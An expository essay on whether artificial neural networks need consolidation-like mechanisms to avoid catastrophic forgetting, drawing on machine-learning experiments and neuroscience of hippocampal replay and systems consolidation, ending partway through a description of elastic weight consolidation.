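# Do artificial memory systems need consolidation to avoid catastrophic forgetting?

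## What is catastrophic forgetting, and what would count as consolidation?

Catastrophic forgetting is the large, rapid loss of earlier learning that tends to occur when an artificial neural network trains on something new. Psychologists described it in small networks at the end of the 1980s, and it still affects language models in 2026. It is a central obstacle to continual learning, which means learning from a sequence of tasks or data while keeping what was learned before. People do this far better, and a common explanation is consolidation, the slow processes in the brain that make a new memory durable after an experience and fit it in among older ones. Whether an artificial memory needs something similar depends partly on how it works and partly on what "consolidation" and "need" mean, since each term has several meanings.

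### How learning one thing damages another

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. The network takes an input, such as the pixels of an image, and produces an answer. The units between the input and the answer are called "hidden" units. What the network has learned is stored across its weights rather than in a separate place for each fact, and each answer depends on a great many weights.

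Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In a network with several layers, backpropagation computes the gradient. The loss covers only the examples in current use, so if these are all new, the calculation does not include the old ones.

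Three weights are enough to see what follows. Let a learner compute $y = w \cdot x$, that is, multiply each of three input numbers by its weight and add the results. Item A is the input (1, 1, 0) with target 1. Item B is the input (0, 1, 1) with target 0. The weights start at zero, and for each item in turn the learner makes the smallest weight change that produces the right answer. This rule is less artificial than it looks. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study exactly this kind of learner, and they point out that gradient descent, run to convergence on the current item, ends at the fitting solution closest to where it began. For a single item the change is

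$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{y - w_{\text{old}} \cdot x}{\|x\|^2}\, x$$

The error for A is 1 and $\|x\|^2$ is 2, so the learner adds half of (1, 1, 0) and arrives at w = (0.5, 0.5, 0). B now gives 0.5, but its target is 0, so the learner subtracts a quarter of (0, 1, 1) and arrives at w = (0.5, 0.25, −0.25). B then gives the correct output of 0, but the output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.75, although the learner has received no new information about A.

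Fitting B damages the answer to A through the middle weight, the only one that both items use. In general, fitting B shifts the answer to A by the error on B times $A \cdot B / \|B\|^2$, which here is −0.5 × 1/2 = −0.25. Interference therefore requires both an overlap between the inputs and an error on the new item that forces the weights to move. Overlap also makes generalisation possible. Before any training on B, the learner already answered 0.5 to it because B resembles A. If 0.5 had been correct, this would have been a successful generalisation, and learning B would not have changed the answer to A. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, likewise observes that the single set of shared weights that lets full-sized networks generalise is also the root cause of their forgetting.

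Evron and colleagues find that when a learner sees two tasks once each, and some set of weights would solve both, it forgets most if the angle between their inputs is intermediate. If the inputs are nearly the same, learning A leaves little error on B to correct. If they are orthogonal (their product $A \cdot B$ is zero), the correction for B doesn't affect A. Their bound on forgetting peaks at 45 degrees, and items A and B are at 60. They measure forgetting as the average squared error over everything seen so far, which is about 0.03 for the two items. That is mild, but they also construct long sequences of tasks in which the same plain procedure forgets almost everything.

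The weights (1, 0, 0) answer both items correctly, so lack of capacity does not explain the loss on A. A learner that kept training on A while fitting B, or left the middle weight unchanged, could have found such a solution. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) stress in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that the same holds for deep networks: a network that loses the first of two tasks when it trains on them in sequence can learn both when training interleaves them. Sequential training steers the network away from weights that work for both tasks.

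### The experiments that gave the problem its name

In the 1980s, researchers knew that new learning would disrupt old learning, but many expected the disruption to be slight. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) tested this idea on a network learning addition. They first trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that contain a two, which include 1+2 and 2+1 from the first list.

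French reports that within one to five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none right. At first it even got the two sums common to both lists wrong. McCloskey and Cohen changed the number of hidden units and the learning rate, trained longer on the first list and froze some of the weights, but the effect remained. They called it catastrophic because people who learn two conflicting lists of word pairs forget the earlier list gradually.

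Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, studied catastrophic forgetting in recognition, the ability to tell whether one has met an item before. He used encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input as their output, so an accurate copy can indicate that an item is familiar. He trained the networks on items one after another and then tested them. They rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. A less discussed finding is that their ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones either declined with further learning or rose and fell irregularly. This is arguably the worse failure for a model of human memory, since more study should make old and new items easier to tell apart.

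The early experiments tested exact recall, counting an item as forgotten if the output units were not close enough to the original answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead proposed measuring "savings", or how much faster a network relearns material than it first learned it. French reports that, by this measure, many networks that seemed to have forgotten everything recovered their old associations very quickly. Later work found cases where more was lost. A fall in accuracy can therefore mean that the weights no longer hold the information, or only that the network no longer turns it into the right output, and a remedy for one problem may not fix the other.

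Catastrophic forgetting persists in large models. *MSSR* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models (training them further for a particular purpose), starts from the fact that models tuned on one task after another often get worse at the earlier ones. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports forgetting in models from 160 million to 12 billion weights, across four model families. In the five settings where its experiments froze one part of the model at a time, the forgetting was concentrated in the output weights for tokens (words or pieces of words) that rarely occur in the new text.

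### Stability and plasticity

A memory system has to change enough to learn new things while staying stable enough to remember old ones, which researchers call the stability–plasticity problem. A low rate of forgetting is therefore a poor goal by itself, since a network with every weight frozen forgets nothing but also learns nothing. Scores on both old and new tasks are needed, because their average doesn't show whether a network failed to remember or failed to learn. A network that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a network that scores 100% on the old task and 0% on the new one.

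Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting in Language Models* that the trade-off between learning and retention, which many writers treat as unavoidable, depends on whether the training objective rewards keeping old behaviour and whether the network has spare capacity. They trained two small language models further on Spanish, penalising any change in each model's predictions on text it had generated itself. One model had originally trained on 20 tokens per weight, the other on 17,000. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one had little spare capacity and could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. The conflict is therefore real near the limit of capacity, but well below that limit much of it comes from training objectives that don't reward keeping old behaviour.

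### What the test asks for

Reports of forgetting are hard to compare because researchers test for it differently. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts the tests by what information the network is given during testing. In the paper's simplest example, a network trains on images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, one pair of digits at a time, for five pairs.

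In a task-incremental test, the network receives the image and the pair it comes from, so it only has to choose between two digits. In a domain-incremental test, it receives only the image, but it doesn't need to identify the pair because the possible answers are the same for every pair (even or odd, for example). In a class-incremental test, it again receives only the image and must identify which of the ten digits it shows. The accuracies below, averaged over the five pairs, compare ordinary training on one pair after another with training on all the digits at once.

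| Test | Question to the network | In sequence | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which digit of this known pair? | 84% | nearly 100% |
| Domain-incremental | Which of two recurring categories? | 60% | 99% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits? | 20% | 98% |

Guessing would score 50% on the first two tests and 10% on the last. The 20% is about what a network would score if it had kept only the final pair and answered every image with one of those two digits. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection of colour photographs in a hundred categories, sequential training scored 61%, 18% and 8% on the same tests, compared with 79%, 47% and 50% for joint training.

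Some of the class-incremental shortfall is not forgetting in the strict sense. Suppose a network learns to tell 0 from 1, later learns to tell 2 from 3, and keeps both skills perfectly. It still has never been trained to tell 1 from 2, which the class-incremental test requires, so a method that only preserves old skills can fall short. The task-incremental test can be too easy, because one can train a separate small network for each pair and switch between them, so that no forgetting occurs. A claim that some mechanism "prevents catastrophic forgetting" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these tests it passed.

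### What counts as consolidation-like

The term "consolidation" comes from the study of the brain. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that memories first form through changes in the hippocampal system and only gradually come to depend on the neocortex. A definition for machines should not require a hippocampus or neocortex. A consolidation-like mechanism is a process, distinct from first learning, that changes how a system stores or protects something it has already acquired, so that the item survives later learning. This excludes anything that only improves first learning, such as a larger network, and any process that reorganizes a memory without helping it survive later learning.

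Three kinds of method could count as consolidation. The first protects old knowledge by identifying the weights that matter for it and making them harder to change. The second, usually called replay, mixes old material into the new training, using either a stored sample or examples that the network generates itself. The third transfers knowledge from a store that learns quickly into one that changes slowly, for instance by training a second network to reproduce the first one's outputs.

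Published surveys classify the remedies differently. Evron and colleagues divide them into replay, regularisation (penalties on change) and the isolation of parameters. The 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues has six families. One of them, functional regularisation, penalises changes in the network's outputs at selected inputs. Van de Ven and colleagues note that this can be read as replay with the network's own earlier answers as the targets, so it belongs with repeating. Neither scheme has a separate category for transfer. The closest example in the chapter is a model of synaptic consolidation in which every connection has two weights. The fast weight follows the current loss but is pulled towards the slow weight, which gradually absorbs what the fast one has learned. The model therefore combines protection and transfer within a single connection.

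Retraining on old data is a borderline case of consolidation. Companies often handle new data by training a fresh network on everything, old and new, despite the cost. This does not count as consolidation, because the company discards the old network, so its knowledge never has to survive later learning. Continuing to train the existing network on the full mixture does count, because it is replay with a complete archive. The two procedures may cost similar amounts and produce similar networks, so the label should not matter much.

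Freezing weights after a task also counts as consolidation, since it is the most extreme form of protection. Giving every task its own network from the start does not count, because nothing happens to a task's knowledge after the network has learned it. Many systems combine the two by freezing a pretrained network and training small additions on top. Freezing protects what the network learned in pretraining, but training on new tasks can still overwrite what the additions learned earlier unless each task's additions are kept separate.

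The most consequential borderline case is a system that looks facts up. It can write a new fact into a database or a text file without changing its weights. Adding an entry doesn't disturb the others, and the new entry needs no further processing, so by the definition this is durable memory without consolidation. It would become consolidation-like if the system later merged entries, rewrote them to make them last, or trained its weights on them. A language model also picks up information from its current input without consolidation. This changes no weights, and the information is lost with the input unless something saves it.

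*A Deafening Silence* describes a remedy that is harder to classify, a change to one setting in Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by an estimate of how large that weight's recent gradients have been, so weights with tiny gradients can still take sizeable steps. A constant called ε, added to the divisor, limits this effect, and the remedy raises ε for the output weights alone. This removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven configurations where training was stable. Repairing the drifted weights after training recovered less than 5%. The change keeps no record of what the model had learned and performs no separate step on it; it only makes new learning less destructive. It therefore falls outside the definition of consolidation, although it prevents a large share of the loss.

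### What "need" could mean

The weakest claim is that a consolidation-like mechanism helps. Researchers can support it by comparing a system that has the mechanism with one that doesn't, giving both the same data and budget, and testing them on old and new tasks. The result depends heavily on the baseline, and a mechanism can look helpful only because the baseline is weak. In task-incremental tests, van de Ven and colleagues (2022) found that every method beat a single network trained on the tasks in sequence, but most did worse than a set of smaller separate networks with the same total number of weights.

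A stronger claim, which removal experiments can test, is that a particular system fails without the mechanism. Marek and colleagues trained a language model with two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding modulo 1000. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. When training also replayed examples generated by a frozen copy of the model, it lost no accuracy on the earlier tasks. This shows that the model needed replay under that training, but not that other designs need it, or even that the same design would need it under gentler training. In other experiments, Marek and colleagues found that a low learning rate also reduces forgetting, though training then takes many more steps. A fair removal experiment would therefore readjust the system's other settings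 before concluding that it needs the mechanism.

The strongest claim is that every system needs such a mechanism. Only a proof from stated assumptions could establish this, because however many systems fail without the mechanism, the next design may succeed. One working counterexample is enough to refute it. Without conditions, the claim is already false, because inputs that do not overlap cause no interference in the linear learner, and a separate network for each task prevents forgetting. Any version worth arguing about has to specify conditions, for example that tasks overlap, that the network has a limited size, that it is not told which task it faces, and that it is not allowed to look up the answer.

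Researchers do make cautious claims of this sort. The 2024 chapter calls replay important and "perhaps necessary" for large and complex problems. For class-incremental learning, the 2022 comparison suggests that a system may have to use either replay or templates, which are stored descriptions of each category that it matches new inputs against. Part of the evidence is a tally of methods that failed on two image collections, which proves little, but the argument behind it is stronger. If two categories never appear together, the system must compare them either during training, with replay, or when it answers, with templates. But a template can be as simple as the average of a category's examples, as computed by a network that stays frozen throughout. The system stores it once and never revisits it. If the argument is right, it shows that a class-incremental learner must keep some information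 about its old categories, which is a weaker requirement than consolidating them.

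## How does the brain store new memories without losing old ones?

The brain can learn some things from a single exposure and keep them for decades, and learning a new fact seldom erases an old one. Two processes, both called consolidation, may help explain this. Synaptic consolidation stabilises individual connections between neurons within minutes to hours of learning. Systems consolidation reorganises a memory over weeks to years, so that it depends less on the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, and more on the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Most experiments on either process test whether a new memory survives, and there is much less evidence on whether consolidation also protects older memories.

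### Stabilising a connection

Neurons pass signals to one another at synapses, whose strengths are roughly analogous to the weights in an artificial network. When one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the synapse between them can strengthen, an effect called long-term potentiation. The early phase of this effect fades within hours, while the late phase lasts much longer and generally requires new proteins. Drugs that block protein synthesis soon after learning often weaken the later memory, but some memories have formed despite high doses, so new proteins may not always be necessary.

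A neuron has thousands of synapses, and the new proteins must reach the few that have just changed. In 1997 Uwe Frey and Richard Morris proposed that this happens through synaptic tagging and capture. Stimulation leaves a temporary chemical tag at a synapse, and strong stimulation also makes the cell produce proteins. These spread through the cell, but only tagged synapses capture them. In slices of rat hippocampus, Frey and Morris strongly stimulated one set of inputs, then weakly stimulated a second set leading to the same neurons. Weak stimulation alone would have produced only the early phase, but after the strong stimulation the second set stayed strengthened. The tag decayed in less than three hours. Whether a change at one synapse lasts can therefore depend on activity at other synapses around the same time.

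Capture makes a change last even if it harms older memories. If the three-weight learner in the previous section had frozen its weights after learning item B, it would have preserved the damage to item A along with the new answer. Synaptic consolidation can protect A only if it happens before B is learned and makes the shared synapse harder to change. Weight-protecting methods in machine learning are based on this idea.

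### From hippocampus to neocortex

McClelland and colleagues described how systems consolidation works in 1995, building on David Marr's work from the early 1970s. An experience first produces a pattern of activity across wide areas of the neocortex. Nerve pathways carry a compressed version to the hippocampus, where a small share of the neurons respond, each to a particular combination of elements. Because so few respond, similar events share few neurons, and storing one does little harm to the memory of the other. Synapses in the hippocampus change a great deal, and afterwards a fragment of the event can bring back the whole pattern, which return pathways re-create in the neocortex.

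This happens when something reminds a person of the event, and also during rest and sleep. Each time, synapses in the neocortex change slightly, until the neocortex can produce the pattern on its own. The paper's example is a viewer who hears Neil Armstrong speak from the Moon during a party for a grandfather's 70th birthday. If the memory returns many times in different settings, it keeps Armstrong's words but loses the party.

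The 1995 account explained fast learning by long-term potentiation. Quanta Magazine's *A new type of neuroplasticity rewires the brain after a single experience* (2026) describes a newer candidate mechanism that emerged from recordings Jeffrey Magee's group began making in rodents in 2014. The hippocampus also has to keep some events separate and connect others. Agencia SINC's *Hallan cómo el cerebro encuentra un equilibrio* reports that researchers at Spain's Instituto de Neurociencias trace part of this ability to a type of neuron in the dentate gyrus, one of the hippocampus's input regions.

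Early evidence for offline reactivation came from Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton, who recorded 50 to 100 neurons at a time in the rat hippocampus. Cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it later rested or slept in a different apparatus. They had not done so during sleep before the exploration. The reactivation occurred during sharp waves, which are bursts of activity lasting about a tenth of a second. Researchers now usually call a sharp wave and the fast oscillation that accompanies it a sharp-wave ripple.

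The second step, in which the hippocampus re-creates patterns in the neocortex, was harder to observe, and according to the 1995 paper there was little direct evidence of it. Since then, a team at NYU Langone has recorded from both regions at once and found hub cells in the hippocampus that are active in waking and again in sleep ripples, Neuroscience News reports. *Electrophysiological mechanisms of human memory consolidation* found that, in people, activity specific to items seen before a rest period reappeared around ripples during non-REM sleep, but not around ripples in waking. These observations are consistent with a transfer to the neocortex, but they don't establish that the ripples cause one.

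### What amnesia shows

The first strong evidence came from H.M., a patient whom William Scoville and Brenda Milner described in 1957. Surgeons had removed large parts of both his hippocampi and nearby tissue. He could barely form new memories of events and had lost those from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories seemed intact. Patients with similar damage still learn skills through practice and can slowly learn facts they encounter very often, as expected if the neocortex learns by itself in small steps.

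In some severe cases the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more and is worst for the most recent events. This gradient could arise without memories moving between brain regions. Every experience might leave two independent traces from the start, a strong one in the hippocampus that fades quickly and a weak one elsewhere that fades slowly. Damage to the hippocampus would then have little effect on old memories, because their hippocampal traces would already have faded.

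Animal experiments can separate the two explanations. If the trace outside the hippocampus only fades, an animal without a hippocampus should never do better on an older memory than on a newer one. But McClelland and colleagues cite three studies, two in rats and one in monkeys, in which animals did better on older memories. In both rat studies, animals lesioned within a day of learning performed at chance, while those lesioned later did much better, so the trace outside the hippocampus had grown stronger in between. In one of these studies, by Jeansok Kim and Michael Fanselow, the rats had received shocks paired with a tone. Early lesions removed their fear of the place where they were shocked but not of the tone, so the surgery had not caused a general loss of fear or memory.

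This is good evidence that a new memory can gain strength outside the hippocampus. It isn't evidence that old memories are protected from later learning, which might still erase a memory that survived surgery.

### Rival readings of the same patients

According to multiple trace theory, which Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed in 1997, memories of episodes never leave the hippocampus. Each time someone recalls an episode, the hippocampus stores another trace of it, so older memories have more copies and partial damage is less likely to destroy them all. Older memories can therefore survive hippocampal damage better than newer ones without having moved to the neocortex. General facts can be stored in the neocortex, and on this view the memories that seem preserved in amnesic patients are mostly of that kind, accurate but impersonal and short of detail.

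The theories differ on what happens to patients with complete hippocampal damage. If Nadel and Moscovitch are right, even these patients' oldest memories of events should lose their richness. The evidence is mixed, partly because lesions are rarely complete or confined to the hippocampus and partly because richness is hard to score. Brain imaging by Frank Haist and colleagues counts against Nadel and Moscovitch's theory, since it found that the hippocampus contributed little to memories more than a few years old.

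Contextual binding theory, which Andrew Yonelinas and colleagues set out in 2019, holds that the hippocampus always links the content of an episode to its context, and that people forget mainly because other memories share similar contexts. On this view, sleep after learning helps because the sleeper takes in little that could interfere, and reactivation may be lingering activity from the recent past with no special storage function. The theory's supporters cite the many animal studies in which hippocampal lesions harmed old and recent memories equally. These results are hard to explain under the standard account.

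If either rival theory is right, the brain stores episodes as separate memories that stay where they are. Gradual transfer would then explain general knowledge but not how memories of particular events survive.

### Interrupting ripples

Researchers can test whether reactivation is only a by-product by disrupting ripples, which should not harm memory if it is. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used brief electrical pulses to cut ripples short in sleeping rats. These rats learned a spatial task more slowly than rats that received the same pulses just after their ripples. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* cites work in which lengthening ripples improved memory and cutting them short impaired it. Together, these results strongly suggest that ripples help a new memory last.

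The ripple results don't show where the memory ends up, because tests a few hours or days later can't distinguish a memory that has moved to the neocortex from one that has become more stable inside the hippocampus. The results are therefore compatible with multiple trace theory. They are harder to reconcile with a version of contextual binding in which reactivation has no effect.

### Why have a fast store and a slow one?

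Complementary learning systems theory, as the 1995 proposal came to be called, explains why a brain with a single memory store would do badly if it wrote new knowledge directly to the neocortex, even if that is where the knowledge ends up.

The argument starts from statistics. Much of what is worth knowing is a regularity across many experiences, and any one experience is a noisy sample of it. McClelland and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that estimates how strongly the activities $a_i$ and $a_j$ of two units go together:

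$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\,(a_i a_j - w_{ij})$$

When the learning rate $\varepsilon$ is 1, the weight reflects only the latest experience. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes it a running average over many. If experiences are independent, the random error in the weight settles at $\sqrt{\varepsilon/(2-\varepsilon)}$ times the standard deviation of single experiences, which is 23% for a rate of 0.1 and 7% for a rate of 0.01. But at a rate of 0.01, a single experience moves the weight only 1% of the way towards the value that experience alone would give. No setting of $\varepsilon$ therefore gives both a reliable average and a usable record of a recent experience.

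Another reason to train networks with several layers slowly is that large weight changes undo one another. The gradient gives the effect of changing each weight while the others stay fixed, but training changes them all at once.

A single fast store could avoid interference by using sparse codes with almost no overlap, but it would lose the generalisation that overlap makes possible. In this theory, the brain therefore uses two systems. The hippocampus quickly stores the particulars of experience in codes that barely overlap. The neocortex learns slowly in overlapping codes, and the hippocampus trains it by repeatedly presenting recent events interleaved with other experiences.

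### The penguin

The 1995 paper tested this on a small network first built by David Rumelhart. The network learned facts about eight living things: two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. Given "robin" and "can", for example, it had to switch on "grow", "move" and "fly". As it trained, it came to represent similar things similarly. By pass 200 through the facts, it had separated plants from animals, and by pass 500 it had also separated birds from fish and trees from flowers. When the researchers taught it only that a sparrow is a bird, mixing this with the old facts, it inferred most of a sparrow's other properties.

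They then taught the trained network about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. In focused training they presented only the penguin facts, over and over. In interleaved training they added those facts to the full set and continued as before, with the same learning rate.

The network learned about the penguin much faster with focused training, but it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its accuracy improved slightly for fish, since the new facts were true of them, and got much worse for birds. With interleaved training, the network eventually learned about the penguin too, though it took longer, even counting only presentations of the penguin. There was almost no interference, because continued training on the old facts kept correcting the shared weights.

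In the theory, the hippocampus supplies the new item, while much of the old material comes from the world, where the learner keeps encountering robins and salmon. A system that copies this arrangement would need another source of old examples if its surroundings changed permanently, because it could not rely on encountering them again.

### Fast learning of things that fit

In 2007, Dorothy Tse and colleagues reported a result that seemed to contradict the idea that the neocortex learns slowly. *Integration of new information in memory* (McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen, 2020) describes the experiment in detail. Rats learned to pair six flavours with six places in a two-by-three-metre arena. When a rat tasted a flavour in the start box, it could find more of that flavour buried at the matching place. The rats took weeks to learn all six pairs. They then had a single session with two new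 pairs, each at a place near a familiar one. About two days later, the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in half of the rats. The rats without a hippocampus remembered the new pairs as well as the control rats did.

The neocortex had therefore taken up new associations within 48 hours, although neocortical learning was thought to take weeks. This speed depended on prior knowledge, since rats with an intact hippocampus learned six new pairs in an unfamiliar arena as slowly as they had the first time. The hippocampus was still needed for new learning, because the operated rats could not learn any further pairs, even in the familiar arena.

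McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, returned to the penguin network to explain this. He uses "schema" to mean a structure in which every item has a definite place. He taught the trained network, without interleaving, either a trout whose properties matched those of the known salmon or a cardinal whose properties matched those of the robin. The network learned each quickly and with very little interference. Trained the same way on the penguin, it learned more slowly and with far more interference. Every error signal for the trout moves the new item towards "fish", so the network only has to attach a new input to an existing representation. The penguin's error signals move it towards both "bird" and "fish", and partly cancel. The penguin ends up between the two, and the remaining error forces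 changes in later weights that all the animals share.

The 2020 paper put this into mathematics, using a simplified network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearities. The facts break down into independent dimensions, such as plant versus animal or bird versus fish. If a dimension has final strength $s$ and the network already has it at strength $a(0)$, its strength at time $t$ is

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} + s/a(0) - 1}$$

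where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. Take a dimension with $s = 1$. Starting from 0.001, the network needs about 3.5τ to reach half strength. Starting from 0.4, it needs 0.2τ, roughly a seventeenth of the time. Learning in each layer of weights depends on what the other layer already contains, so a dimension that is nearly absent from both starts very slowly.

Most new items fit existing knowledge only in part. McClelland and colleagues taught their network about a sparrowhawk, which was fierce like the hawk, small like the sparrow, and had one feature of its own. The network quickly learned what the bird shared with other animals, but it had to develop a new dimension to distinguish the sparrowhawk from the sparrow and the hawk. Until it did, its performance on the known birds got worse. Slow interleaving is therefore still necessary, as the theory originally claimed, but only for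 the part of an item that existing knowledge cannot express, and it can focus on the known items most similar to the new one.

All of this concerns artificial networks, and the match with the rats is an analogy. The paper conjectures that hippocampal replay during and after the single session trained the neocortex many times, which would make the rats' learning less sudden than it looks.

### Consolidating only what generalises

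Weinan Sun, James Fitzgerald, Andrew Saxe and colleagues (2023) asked how much of a memory should move from the hippocampus to the neocortex. In their model, a "teacher", the environment, produces examples that are partly predictable and partly noise. A "notebook", representing the hippocampus, records them exactly, and a "student", representing the neocortex, learns from the notebook's replays. If the world is fully predictable, the student should copy everything. If it is noisy, the student's predictions about new cases improve at first, then get worse as it starts to fit the noise in those particular examples. Transfer should stop at that turning point, which comes earlier in a noisier world. The researchers also discuss how the stopping point depends on noise in Brain Inspired's *BI 120 James Fitzgerald, Andrew Saxe, Weinan Sun* (2021).

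On this view, a memory's age matters less than how predictable its content is, and unpredictable details stay in the hippocampus indefinitely. That would explain why some amnesic patients lose more recent memories than old ones, while others lose both alike. The view also incorporates much of multiple trace theory's account of episodic memory. The 1995 paper proposed a different mechanism with a similar outcome, in which hippocampal traces often decay before the neocortex has learned their unusual details. Sun and colleagues show what an efficient system would do, but it is not yet known whether the brain can estimate predictability and stop transferring unpredictable details.

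### Does consolidation protect what was already there?

The evidence that consolidation protects old knowledge comes mainly from the penguin simulation and later ones based on it. In 1995 McClelland and colleagues also reported one observation from living brains, citing a personal communication from Michael Merzenich. Highly repetitive practice of a single movement made the relevant areas of sensory cortex lose their fine distinctions, and control of the limb broke down. Interleaved practice on varied exercises could correct this in both monkeys and people. These effects closely resemble those of focused and interleaved training in the simulations, although the interleaving came from physiotherapy and not from the hippocampus.

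French and Ferrara, in *Modeling time perception in rats*, present evidence of catastrophic interference in rats that learned to time intervals. Jeffrey Ellenbogen and colleagues reported in 2006 that sleep helped protect people's memory of a list of word pairs from interference by a conflicting list learned afterwards, but a replication published in 2020 did not find this effect.

Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that the hippocampus of sleeping mice tended to replay new and old memories at different times, which could keep them from interfering with each other. Theorists had suggested that the brain prevents interference by interleaving the two at random. For *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay*, the researchers recorded from the hippocampus while filming the pupils, which they could do because mice sleep with their eyes open (US National Institute of Mental Health, *How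 the Brain Creates New Memories While Maintaining Old Ones*). During non-REM sleep, the pupils shrank and widened in a cycle of about a minute. Replay of recent experience dominated when the pupils were small, and replay of older memories was more common when they were large.

*Window to the soul* (Chang and Tang, 2025) describes behavioural tests in which mice learned over several days where a sugar reward lay in a board full of holes, and then learned a new location. While the mice slept afterwards, researchers used light to disrupt ripples only when the pupils were small. The mice forgot the new location but remembered the familiar one. In mice that had learned a single location, the same disruption during large-pupil periods did no detectable harm.

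This ties new memories to ripples more precisely than earlier work did. The evidence that old memories are protected is only indirect, because no manipulation in the study damaged one. A direct test would suppress the replay of an old memory over many nights while the animal learned something that conflicts with it, and then check whether the old memory was damaged. The result is also compatible with the interleaving argument, because old and new memories still alternate every minute or so, and blocks that short may work as well as a random mixture for a slow learner.

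Other work suggests that pupil size reflects a broader brain state. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* reports that slow swings in noradrenaline, a chemical that also affects the pupil, divide non-REM sleep into substates linked to memory performance. Dash, Claudino and colleagues (2026), in *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans*, found that replay also coincided with smaller pupils in 25 people learning a sequence of movements, but the study covered only the new skill. Besides separating memories, the brain can link them. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* found that joint reactivation, mostly during waking, connects memories formed on different days.

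### Protection at the moment of learning

Another way to keep memories stable relies on dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Sebastian Onasch and colleagues published a model of this in *Neuron* in 2026, which SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) summarises. Each excitatory neuron in their simulated network has several branches. Inhibitory signals that depend on the context let synapses on some branches change and hold the others fixed. One neuron can therefore belong to several overlapping groups, each storing a different memory through different branches, without new learning changing the earlier connections. The network could recall a group from partial input, and it used sounds to distinguish similar-looking images.

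Wilmes and Clopath (2023), in *Dendrites help mitigate the plasticity-stability dilemma*, had already proposed controlling change separately in each dendritic branch. There is evidence for some of the biology this would require. Mesa (2026) reports in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* that dendrites in the hippocampus can act independently of the cell body, and MIT researchers found that synapses in one region of a visual neuron's dendrites differ in several ways from others on the same cell. But the mechanism itself still needs experimental confirmation, according to The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026).

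If the brain does use context to select which branches open, this would protect old memories without replay, transfer or any later processing of what the network has learned. It would depend on a reliable signal of context. If a familiar context returned with facts that contradicted the old ones, the same branches would presumably open again, and the older memory would be as exposed to overwriting as in an ordinary network.

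## Is it enough to protect the connections that hold old knowledge?

The most direct way to imitate synaptic consolidation in a machine is to work out which weights the old knowledge depends on and make them harder to change. This works well when the network can learn the new material through weights that the old material hardly uses. It works less well when old and new must share weights, and it often fails when the network has to tell new categories apart from old ones. Some newer methods protect combinations of weights instead of single weights, which avoids some of these problems but requires a fuller record of the old material.

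### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. A large network can usually do a task equally well with many different settings of its weights, so some setting that solves a new task B probably lies close to the one the network found for task A. EWC searches near the old setting by pulling each weight toward its old value, and it pulls harder on weights that matter more to A.

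The justification is Bayesian. Training can be seen as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If the data come in two independent parts, $D_A$ and $D_B$, then

$$\log p(w \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid w) + \log p(w \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The first term involves only the new data, and the last doesn't depend on the weights. The middle term, a probability distribution over possible weight settings, contains everything the old data imply about the weights. The learner uses this conclusion from the old data as its starting assumption for the new data. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) surveys a family of methods built on this step.

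The exact distribution is far too complicated to compute for a real network. EWC replaces it with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on $w^*_i$, the weight's value at the end of task A. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, so the network ends up minimising

$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w^*_i)^2$$

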